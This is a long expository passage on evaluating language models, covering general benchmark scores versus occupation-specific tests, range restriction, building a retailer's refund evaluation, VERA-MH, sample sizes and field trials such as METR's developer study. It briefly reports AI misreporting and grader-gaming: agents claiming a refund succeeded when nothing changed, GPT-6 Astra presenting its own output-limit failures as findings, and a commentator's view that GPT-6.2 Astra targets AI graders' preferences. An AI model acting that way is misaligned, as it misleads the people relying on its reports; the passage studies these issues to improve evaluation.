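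Passing the predictive test means that the other benchmarks contain useful information that their average loses. It does not mean that the new benchmark adds information, since a benchmark that the others predicted perfectly would be redundant. Zhu says that testing whether it adds information would require hiding the whole economic group or using an outside criterion. The study has no outside criterion, because every score it predicts comes from the same leaderboard, so it can't show whether any of the 12 benchmarks predicts how well a model does paid work.

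### Whether a test for one occupation predicts better

If general scores predict economic benchmarks this well, a test designed for one occupation may add little information. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. Its EconEvals suite includes benchmarks for 43 of GDPval's 44 occupations, with 50 requests in each. A language model wrote each request by playing a worker describing a prompt that had saved time on a task. A stronger model then checked that the request was realistic and answerable. Ten models answered the requests, and an LLM judge compared their answers with those of a reference model.

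The average rank correlation between models' EconEvals scores and their GDPval scores for the same occupation was 0.67. In most of Wan and colleagues' comparisons, their benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as generic capability benchmarks did, and seven of nine results were statistically significant. Occupation-specific tests therefore had some advantage, but ten models are too few to measure it precisely. A single correlation of 0.67 across ten models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over occupations may not make this interval much narrower, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

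The suite's results also suggest that a test designed for a specific kind of work can still mostly measure general ability. Wan and colleagues built 143 other benchmarks from real user requests, each for one work activity. One model had a clear lead on 37 of these, and on 35 of the 37 that model was gpt-oss-120b. It may have been the best of the ten models at nearly everything, or the judge may have preferred its style.

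Cost is the stronger argument for this approach. Wan and colleagues estimate that they spent less than $1,000 writing the occupation requests, while GDPval's tasks cost at least $500,000, though they have only low-to-medium confidence in the second figure. They also concede that GDPval has better tasks, which more often require a finished product, such as a legal brief, and test tool use. A cheap test that correlates with an expensive one can help a buyer decide where to spend money on the other, but GDPval is itself a benchmark, so this comparison also lacks a measure of performance outside benchmarks.

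### When scores do not carry over

Predictions can be much worse for narrower benchmarks and less familiar tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models with publicly available weights on four popular common-sense benchmarks. In HellaSwag, for example, a model must identify the plausible continuation of an everyday situation, and in Social IQA it answers questions about people's motives and reactions. The researchers compared these results with the models' performance on eight other tasks that should draw on similar knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what a speaker implies.

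The benchmarks predicted performance fairly consistently on two of the eight tasks: False Beliefs, which involves tracking what a character wrongly believes, and TRIP, which involves the physical consequences of actions. Results for sarcasm were mixed. On the task about implied meaning, some correlations were negative, so in those cases models that ranked higher for common sense tended to do worse.

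Across all the comparisons, a model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by an average of six places. Unrelated rankings of the 23 models would be expected to differ by 7.7 places. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on another task had, on average, little more than one model in common at best. A buyer who chose a model for one of these tasks by its score on one of these benchmarks would often have chosen badly.

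The benchmarks' names were not a reliable guide to which tasks they would predict. Overall, matching pairs (social benchmarks with social tasks, physical benchmarks with physical tasks) had weaker correlations than mismatched pairs.

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether the benchmarks predict anything that general ability does not. After they controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated benchmarks, no correlation remained statistically significant, but 23 models is a small sample for so many adjustments. They separately predicted the results of each model family from the other five. Adding commonsense scores considerably improved these predictions for False Beliefs and TRIP, with R² values of 0.48 and 0.45 for accuracy. The benchmarks therefore provide some useful information, but only for certain tasks.

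Other researchers have revised all four benchmarks by removing bad items or rewording the text, but none of the revised versions was a consistently better predictor than the original. The original WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous references, had a correlation of 0.88 with False Beliefs, compared with 0.35 for the reworded version. Better items can make a score reflect performance on the test more accurately without making it more useful for predicting performance elsewhere.

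Some of the weak results may be due to the eight tasks rather than the benchmarks. The smallest task had 31 items, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% would typically score about nine points too high or too low by chance, and such noise weakens correlations. The largest models had 72 billion parameters and came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The researchers also scored each model by the probability it gave each answer option, not by answers it wrote. The correlations may therefore be stronger or weaker for the leading models of late 2026.

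These findings are compatible with Zhu's 77%. An average of 11 benchmarks is less noisy than a single one, and Zhu was predicting scores on prominent benchmarks, which developers have reason to work on. Refund requests probably fall between the two cases, because developers train models for customer service but not on one shop's policy.

### Choosing among similar models

Even a strong correlation can be of little use to a buyer who has already narrowed the choice. Zhu's 77% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88, the square root of 0.77. Suppose a leaderboard average predicts refund accuracy equally well, which is a generous assumption, and refund accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across all models. Differences in general score then account for a spread of 8.8 points, and everything else for about 4.7. These spreads combine as squares, so 8.8² + 4.7² is roughly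 10².

Now the retailer draws up a shortlist of models near the top of the leaderboard, whose general scores have only 30% of the original spread. The part of the spread due to general score shrinks from 8.8 points to 2.6. The other part is still 4.7 points, because choosing models with similar general scores does nothing to make them alike in other ways. Statisticians call the resulting fall in correlation range restriction. If r is the correlation across all models and u is the shortlist's spread as a fraction of the full spread, then

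correlation on the shortlist = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.88 and u = 0.30, the estimated correlation within the shortlist is about 0.49. The general score therefore explains only 24% of the variance in refund accuracy on the shortlist, compared with 77% across all models.

The formula assumes that refund accuracy rises in a straight line with general score, that the spread around the line is the same for weak and strong models, and that the retailer chose the shortlist by general score alone. The first two assumptions could fail if the best models all score close to 100% on refunds. The result is also an average over many possible shortlists. If the true correlation is 0.49, the correlation measured on a single shortlist of five models could easily fall anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.96.

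On the same numbers, general scores reliably predict which of two models will be more accurate on refunds only when the scores are far apart. Suppose the spread around the line follows a bell curve. If one model is two standard deviations behind another on general score, its expected refund accuracy is 17.6 points lower, and it would be more accurate less than 1% of the time. If it is only 0.3 standard deviations behind, the expected gap is 2.6 points, and it would be more accurate about 35% of the time.

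Published correlations often cover a very wide range of models. Epoch AI's figures for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI notes that models separated by years differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A buyer at the end of 2026 would be choosing from a much narrower range, where general scores may predict performance on specific tasks less well.

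The order of leading models can change with the task. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports general index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On the software engineering index, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so a buyer who chose a programming model by its general score would have picked the weaker one on those benchmarks. A two-point lead can also easily disappear, because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results arrive. Its newsletter of 23 October 2026 put Fable 5.1 at 166.

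### The case for general scores

General scores are most useful when the differences between models are large, or when no test exists for the specific task. A retailer choosing a model to handle refunds could not afford to test every model on the market on several hundred cases and have staff check the replies. A leaderboard lets it rule out most of them at no cost. The retailer's shortlist should still include models a little behind the leaders and any specialised customer-service model, whose general score may understate its ability to handle refunds.

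These scores are also becoming easier to produce. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to items from 163 tasks. In each trial, a statistical method trained on the full results of 55 models estimated the abilities of the other ten from a few items, choosing each item based on the model's earlier answers. After 16 items, it could predict a model's scores on 112 tasks the model had not taken, with an average error of less than seven percentage points. When the method also accounted for how much text each item required, it needed about 85% less text to reach that accuracy.

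An error of seven points is acceptable for screening out weak models, but not for choosing between two that score 91% and 94%. Like Zhu's regression, the method needs other models' results on the tasks it predicts, so the retailer would still have to build a refund test.

A common scale matters most to people who track AI progress over several years. Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy to separate the best models, and older models score close to zero on its replacement. Linking benchmarks solves this. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate that, up to late 2025, the best models were improving each year by about as much as the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also showed that the method can detect a sudden acceleration. Thousands of separate refund tests, each with its own cases and marking rules, could not provide such an estimate or reveal such a change.

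For this purpose, the index's errors on individual tasks matter little if they cancel out across tasks, but they are more serious if they run in the same direction. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for well-known benchmarks, and that makers of open-weight models may do so more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far behind those models are.

The retailer also can't tell from a general score whether even the best model is good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index.

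## How application-specific evaluations are built and where they fail

Suppose the retailer has used a leaderboard to narrow its choice to two models, A and B, and now has to build the refund test itself. The test will resemble the job far more closely than the leaderboard does, but it can still be invalid if it contains the wrong cases, is marked badly or is too small to tell the models apart.

### Starting from the decision

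The retailer should first write down what it is deciding and which results would lead to each choice. It can choose between A and B just by comparing them. To decide whether to let the winner answer customers, it also needs to compare the winner with its current staff, on the same cases and under the same marking rules, and set a limit on how many expensive mistakes it will accept. If managers set that limit after seeing the scores, they will be tempted to pick one that their favourite passes.

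Words such as "helpful" then have to be turned into criteria that someone can check. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents. "Helpful" might mean that it replies within five seconds, suggests a next step and avoids jargon. "Accurate" might mean that its dates and figures match the documents, and that it declines to answer when they don't contain the answer. A program can time the reply, but a person or an LLM judge has to decide whether the wording is clear. The retailer's checks would include whether the payment went through and whether the customer was told the reason for a refusal.

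### Testing the whole product

Customers will deal with a model that follows the retailer's instructions, looks up orders in its database and hands some cases to staff. The evaluation should run these parts together, because changing one can have effects that nobody would predict from testing the model alone.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda et al., 2026) describes a test system that engineers at the software company EPAM built around three applications. One converts Oracle databases to PostgreSQL, another answers questions from documentation, and the third does support work using email and project-tracking software. One configuration change made a system 4.6 percentage points better at recognising what users wanted in one deployment, 3.4 points worse in a second and no different in a third. Testing the change only in the first deployment would have given a team good evidence for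 adopting it there but not elsewhere.

Commey found a much larger reversal when testing prompts on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tests used three sets of 30 cases, one each for extracting data in a fixed format, answering from documents with citations, and following instructions. Stricter rules about the form of the output improved data extraction for both models. But when Commey added generic rules to the end of the user's prompt, Qwen passed 9 of the 30 document questions, down from 26.

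A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance, since at least 17 of the 30 cases must have gone from pass to fail. However, the cases were not independent. Commey wrote a few by hand and generated the rest from them by fixed rules, so the 30 cases repeat a smaller number of situations. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the prompt may affect stronger models less. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can help one application and harm another, but not of how often this happens.

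Testing the whole product also lets the evaluator compare what a system reports with what it did. Grynets and colleagues checked 216 converted pieces of database code against a real Oracle database and confirmed that 108 were correct. Some of the other 108 may also have been correct, but converted code could install without errors and still behave differently from the original. In the support application, the team separately counts runs in which the agent claims success but nothing has changed, as would happen if it announced a refund and never issued it.

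Scores are comparable only if the test conditions match. Before each run, Grynets and colleagues freeze the test plan and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the plan. Their system blocks comparisons between scores from different contexts. The retailer can get most of the benefit by keeping a dated record of the model version, instructions, refund policy, test cases and marking rules.

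### What the logs leave out

Cases from real use are usually better than invented ones, even after the retailer knows how to weight them. But records of past requests include only the customers who managed to make one. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 customers who want a refund give up on the shop's current web form, often because their problem doesn't fit its categories. If a model would decide 95% of the recorded kind of request correctly and 70% of the missing kind, it will score 95% on a test built from the records. In a chatbot that accepted requests in ordinary words, the model would receive both kinds and decide 87.5% of them correctly.

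The retailer would have to look for this in other sources, such as complaints, abandoned forms and calls to the shop, because sampling more of the same records will not reveal it. It should also question past decisions. If staff wrongly refused a class of claims for years, an answer key copied from their decisions will mark a model correct for making the same mistake.

Commey recommends keeping a "golden set" of 50 to 200 cases that cover the known ways a system fails, and running it after every change. For a new application, Commey suggests at least 100 examples. Such a set helps the evaluator notice when an edit to the instructions has broken something. To estimate how many customers will get the right decision, the retailer needs a second set drawn at random, because the golden set's pass rate reflects cases the evaluator deliberately chose for being awkward.

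### Agreeing on what counts as correct

Experienced refund staff should write the marking standard, and at least two of them should then use it to mark the same replies separately. Where they disagree, either one of them made a mistake or the standard is unclear. They can revise the wording and test it on new replies, since agreement on the old ones may only reflect their discussion.

The percentage of replies on which markers agree can be misleading when most replies pass. Chance-corrected measures of agreement usually take the form

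agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two staff members each pass 85 of 100 replies and agree on 90. If each had passed 85 at random, they would have agreed on about 74.5% of the replies (0.85² + 0.15²). Corrected for chance, their agreement is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61, which is much less reassuring than 90%.

An LLM judge needs the same check, and it should also be tested for whether it gives the same verdict when it scores an item again. In the database application, one of Grynets and colleagues' judges changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at temperature 0, which is meant to minimise random variation. Judges can also be expensive. In one set of tests, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as converting the files they were judging.

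Grynets and colleagues check the marking rule by running a null agent, which does no work. When a score looks odd, they examine the test before blaming the model. The retailer can similarly check its marking rule by scoring a system that always gives the same answer.

### VERA-MH, an evaluation for mental health

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these steps to a much more serious task. It tests how safely chatbots respond to people who may be at risk of suicide, not whether they improve anyone's mental health. The developers chose this one danger instead of mental health as a whole so that clinicians could specify what a safe response involves.

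People often disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly, after many messages, so a test made up of single questions would miss many of these disclosures. VERA-MH therefore has a second language model play the user. This model takes on 100 personas that differ in age, isolation, history of suicidal thoughts and willingness to disclose them. Clinicians decided that there should be 30 personas each at high, medium and low risk, plus ten with no risk as a control group. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, each of up to 30 turns.

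An LLM judge then rates each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human help, responds supportively and is clear about the limits of AI. To reach these ratings, the judge answers up to 35 narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with those about the most harmful behaviour. A "yes" settles the rating on that point, and only a chatbot that passes every question on the point can receive the top rating. In earlier versions, the judge saw the whole rubric at once and gave ratings that nobody could trace to a reason.

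Practising clinicians used the rubric to rate the same simulated conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. Agreement was at least 0.77 between clinicians and LLM judges, and 0.78 between the LLM judges. If raters would agree by chance 40% of the time, 0.77 means that they agree on about 86% of ratings. This is strong evidence that different raters can apply the rubric consistently, and that the LLM judge is a reasonable substitute for a clinician who uses it.

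The agreement figures do not show that the simulated conversations resemble those of real people in crisis. In early versions, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers corrected this with instructions, but clinicians can agree about a conversation whether or not it is realistic. Agreement also cannot reveal a danger that the rubric omits, because everyone uses the same rubric.

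If the judge finds no sign of risk, it marks the conversation "not relevant" and excludes it from the ratings. This is right for the control personas. But the judge will also exclude a conversation if it misses a faint hint of risk, and a chatbot is most likely to fail when the hints are faint. Ten per cent of the personas have no risk, so a "not relevant" share far above 10% for noticing risk would be a reason to read the excluded conversations.

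VERA-MH also doesn't test the whole product. It sends messages to the model's API and evaluates only the text that comes back, which leaves out pop-up warnings and any process for transferring users to a human. It treats each conversation separately, so it can't detect harm that builds up over weeks. A product could therefore be safer or more dangerous than its rating suggests.

Most of the test's developers work at Spring Health, a mental health company that has a stake in how the industry defines a safe chatbot. They have partly offset this conflict of interest by publishing the code, personas and rubric, which lets outsiders rerun the test with a different judge. They also took comments for 60 days from clinicians, other developers and people who have experienced suicidal thoughts.

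### How many cases are enough

VERA-MH tests each chatbot in 60 high-risk conversations, two with each of 30 personas. A chatbot that responded dangerously in 1% of such conversations would have a 55% chance of completing all 60 without a dangerous response (0.99⁶⁰ = 0.55). A clean result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, or more if the two conversations with each persona tend to have the same outcome. Belli and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. One dangerous response for every 100 of those people would be 12,000 a week.

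The retailer's comparison of A and B raises a similar problem. Suppose both models answer the same 100 cases, and A gets 80% right and B 86%. If the retailer treats the two scores as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) = 0.053

The 95% interval for B's lead is 6 ± 1.96 × 5.3 points, or about −4 to +16 points, so B could be far better than A or slightly worse.

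This calculation wastes information, because both models saw the same cases. Suppose both were right on 76 and both wrong on 10. Those 86 cases say nothing about which is better. Of the remaining 14, B alone was right on 10 and A alone on 4. If the models were equally good, each of these cases would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, is

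p = 2 × (1,001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 0.18

The numbers in brackets count the ways that 14 tosses can produce 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 heads. If the models were equally good, a result this lopsided would turn up almost one time in five, so the retailer has only weak evidence that B is better. It also lacks evidence that the models are equal, because the paired interval runs from about −1 to +13 points.

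If these are the true proportions, the retailer needs about 300 shared cases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. With separate cases for each model, it would need about 610 per model. If two people each spent five minutes on every reply to the 300 shared cases, the review would take 100 hours of staff time. That may cost much less than a year of wrong refunds, but it explains why so many application-specific evaluations are small.

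A golden set of 100 cases can detect only fairly large failures. If a change to the instructions makes some cases worse and none better, at least six cases must newly fail for the p-value to fall below 0.05. A change that broke three cases in 100 would usually be dismissed as noise, although staff could still read those three and see what went wrong.

Repeated runs cannot replace new cases. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a coding benchmark with tasks from private company code, on matters such as billing and tax, that models are unlikely to have seen in training. The benchmark has 640 scored runs, but they cover only ten tasks and eight combinations of model and harness, or eight runs per task for each combination. The leader, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. If m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task, then

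effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the leader's 80 runs provide as much information about other tasks as 18 independent runs would, and the 95% interval around its score is roughly 16% to 61%. Ten tasks, however realistic, are too few to answer Specific Labs' question of whether a coding agent can do a software engineer's work in the real world.

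### Tuning to the test

While it builds the system, the retailer will try different instructions and keep those that score best. Suppose it tries 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On 100 cases, each score will typically be off by about four points by chance. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average. In practice, different versions tend to fail on the same cases, so the inflation would be smaller, but the winning score would still be too high.

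Held-out cases correct this. With 400 marked cases, the retailer could use 100 for development and hold out 300 for the final comparison. The people who write the instructions should not see the held-out cases, even to learn why a version failed. Each time the retailer uses these cases to choose between versions, they become a little more like development cases, so the retailer needs to keep adding new ones.

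It will need fresh cases anyway, because its policy and stock will change. Commey also notes that AI providers sometimes update a model without announcing a new version. Rerunning the golden set may be enough after a small change, but a new model calls for the full comparison.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In *How close is AI to taking my job*, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tested AI systems on three tasks he picked from his own work, counting a task as done only if he would want to use the result. The systems failed all three. One system moved part of an article from Google Docs to Substack but handled the footnotes badly.

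A single employee who chooses the tasks and marks the results has a stake in the outcome. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports on a broader evaluation, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, each of six models received its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

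The score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfied, and the rubric lists what Epoch AI would expect of a person. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the items they satisfied may have been the easier ones. Epoch AI would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Grynets and colleagues try to prevent this mistake by checking the test first. An average over rubric items barely reflects how badly the mistake would have misled a reader.

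Hong published another round in November, after both companies had released new versions. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. The result also depends on whom the model would replace. Two Claude models that fell short of the employee standard still matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

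People marked the work by hand, which was probably necessary. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an LLM judge might have hidden the shortcomings the test was meant to find. Grynets and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their chatbot tests, where the judge comes from the same family as one of the models being compared. Human markers can be biased too, especially when the question is whether software can do their job. Removing names and mixing in colleagues' work, as METR did when maintainers reviewed code, would reduce that risk.

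A 17-point gap may not be decisive on a test the size of the October round. The uncertainty depends on how much the gap varies from task to task. If it has a standard deviation of 25 points across 11 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 34 points; with a standard deviation of 15, it runs from about 7 to 27. A single attempt per task also can't distinguish a weakness from an unlucky run. The result is reason enough for Epoch AI to try Fable 5.2 first on its own tasks, but it is weak evidence about how the two models compare at office work in general.

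### Transfer and ageing

Another test of professional work ranked the same two models in a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. The paper covers fields in which it expects advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading, and leaves out others, including government and real estate. It describes Astra as bad at software engineering, even though the model came first overall. Both rankings can be right, because designing a chip and drafting a short research report make different demands.

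Model rankings could also depend on whether people or an AI grade the answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may differ from what the user wanted. If so, it would do worse when people grade its work than when an AI does. This is a commentator's impression, and testing it would require people and an AI to grade the same answers.

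The retailer has reason to be wary of relying on another shop's results, even for the same model and the same kind of request. In a single organisation's tests, Grynets and colleagues' configuration change helped one deployment and hurt another. Another shop's results can suggest which models to try, as a leaderboard can.

Results also go out of date quickly. Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and newer models have since replaced all four at the top of their developers' ranges. Tasks go out of date too. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for finding what models still can't do, but it makes the average a poor record of progress. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth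 task with full marks, a 65% average would have been about 68%. If mastered tasks are always dropped, the average could stay at 65% year after year while models take over most of the work.

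## Comparing evaluation scores with results in use

One model has scored highest on the retailer's refund test, which has representative cases and careful marking. To claim that this model will serve customers well, the retailer must still assume that customers, staff and software will behave in the shop as they did in the test. It can check this by measuring a criterion, an outcome outside the test, such as the share of live requests that end in a wrong decision.

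Comparing scores with results in use is the strongest check on a claim about usefulness because those results are less likely to share the test's faults. Two benchmarks can give similar results because they share a flaw such as contamination, but contamination would not reduce the number of customers who wrongly lose their money. Results in use also depend on every step between the model's answer and the customer, including steps that nobody thought to list, but they don't show which step failed, so the retailer still needs the test.

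### Choosing the criterion

The retailer already counts complaints, but they are a poor criterion because customers don't complain about refunds they shouldn't have received. Suppose half of the customers who are wrongly refused complain. In 1,000 requests, one model wrongly refuses 20 and wrongly pays 60, while another wrongly refuses 30 and wrongly pays 10. The first makes 80 mistakes and gets 10 complaints, and the second makes 40 mistakes and gets 15. It would be better to have experienced staff decide a random sample of live cases again, without knowing who or what made the original decision.

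Convenient proxy measures have misled people in more serious settings. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but fell short in use. One system, used in healthcare, selected patients by cost instead of medical need and enrolled too few Black patients.

The choice of criterion can also change how large a benefit appears. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had expected a difference, because people use AI for jobs that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needed. The gap between the speed and value estimates is more informative than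 either estimate alone, because both are self-reported and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

A claim that a system helps also needs a comparison. Mondal and Bhardwaj define utility as a change in what a person can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability in the comparison state

The baseline can be how well people performed before they ever used the system, or how well they would perform without it now. For example, refund staff might make 90% of decisions correctly before a model is introduced and, a year later, 94% with it and 84% without it. The gain is then four percentage points against the old baseline and ten against the new one, but six of those ten points come from staff having lost skill.

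### What each kind of study can establish

A randomized trial assigns the AI system at random, so the groups are alike on average in every other respect, and a difference too large to be luck is evidence that the system caused it. The retailer could send each incoming request at random to the model or to staff. If staff get 6% of decisions wrong and the model gets 4% wrong, the retailer needs about 1,860 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 requests a week, collecting them would take less than four weeks, but experienced staff would then have to decide every request again to identify the errors.

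A trial that randomizes requests can miss effects that spread between customers. If people discover which wording gets money out of the model and share it online, fraud will grow as the retailer uses the model more. A trial on a small share of requests would understate that growth.

In a staged deployment, the retailer gradually extends the model's role. The model might first draft decisions that nobody sees, then draft decisions for staff to approve, and finally handle 5% of requests alone. This limits the damage from a fault and reveals problems that no set of past cases contains, such as a broken link to the payment system. However, a staged deployment gives weaker evidence of the model's benefit. If the model takes over in January, the retailer will compare it with staff who worked through the Christmas rush, and if it starts with easy cases, it will look better than it is. The retailer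 can avoid both problems by running a randomized trial during the rollout, choosing at random which requests move to the next stage.

Following up real cases can detect rare and delayed harm, because it can include everyone the system affects for as long as someone keeps records. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research on a widely used hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. To find the missed cases, researchers had to check patients for whom the system had raised no alert. This kind of study shows how often a system fails, but not whether patients would have done better without it, because it has no comparison group.

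### A model alone and a model with a user

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared how three models performed alone with how people performed when using them. In 2024 they gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. Each person chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used search engines or trusted websites.

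When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Among people using the same models, fewer than 34.5% named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using a model named one, for example, about 47% of the control group did.

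Relevant conditions were missed at two stages. When people had to describe the symptoms themselves, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out information that the model needed. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a dangerous bleed around the brain in nearly the same words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

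People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions, and people named only 1.33 on average. The gap was much smaller for the choice of action, which does not have this problem.

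Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted people's results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did on the matching scenarios, and in several cases the models scored above 80% where people scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their success on a scenario weakly predicted whether real people would choose the right action, but not whether they would name a relevant condition.

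This is a reason to be cautious about tests such as VERA-MH, in which a language model plays the user. But the evidence is limited because ten scenarios per model give imprecise correlations. The comparison is also between scenarios rather than models, so it can't show whether a model with a higher MedQA score helps people more. The participants also weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully than a person reading about it, or might panic and describe it worse.

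### Experienced programmers on their own projects

The developers in METR's trials knew far more about their work than Bean and colleagues' participants knew about medicine. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 people who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks that they wanted to do, and chance then decided whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 tasks, mostly using the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed. The outcome was

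change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The tasks were fixed in advance, so the result could not improve just because the AI tools produced longer code or split one job into several. The time also included revisions made after other developers reviewed the work. This matters because METR later found that maintainers would reject about half of AI-written changes that pass automated tests.

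Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% before they started, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%, but chance had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI group. The researchers adjusted for this using time estimates that the developers had made before the assignment.

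Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but had to prompt the tools, wait for them and check the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the tools did not use.

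Paradis, Grey and colleagues' *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) had found the opposite at Google. In the study, 96 engineers worked on an assigned complex task, and those with AI features were about 21% faster, though the confidence interval was wide. Both results can be right, because familiarity with the work made METR's developers hard to help, and engineers given a new task have less of it.

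METR began a second trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider its data unreliable. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for 47 new developers (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do unaided. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers more selective. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and three take two hours each. The true saving is 31%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will show only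 10%. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit.

METR (2026) estimated time savings from coding agents without running a trial. It analysed 5,305 transcripts of agent sessions by seven of its staff, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. But the transcripts cover only work for which staff had chosen to use the agent, and the time without AI was not measured.

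### Novices in a laboratory

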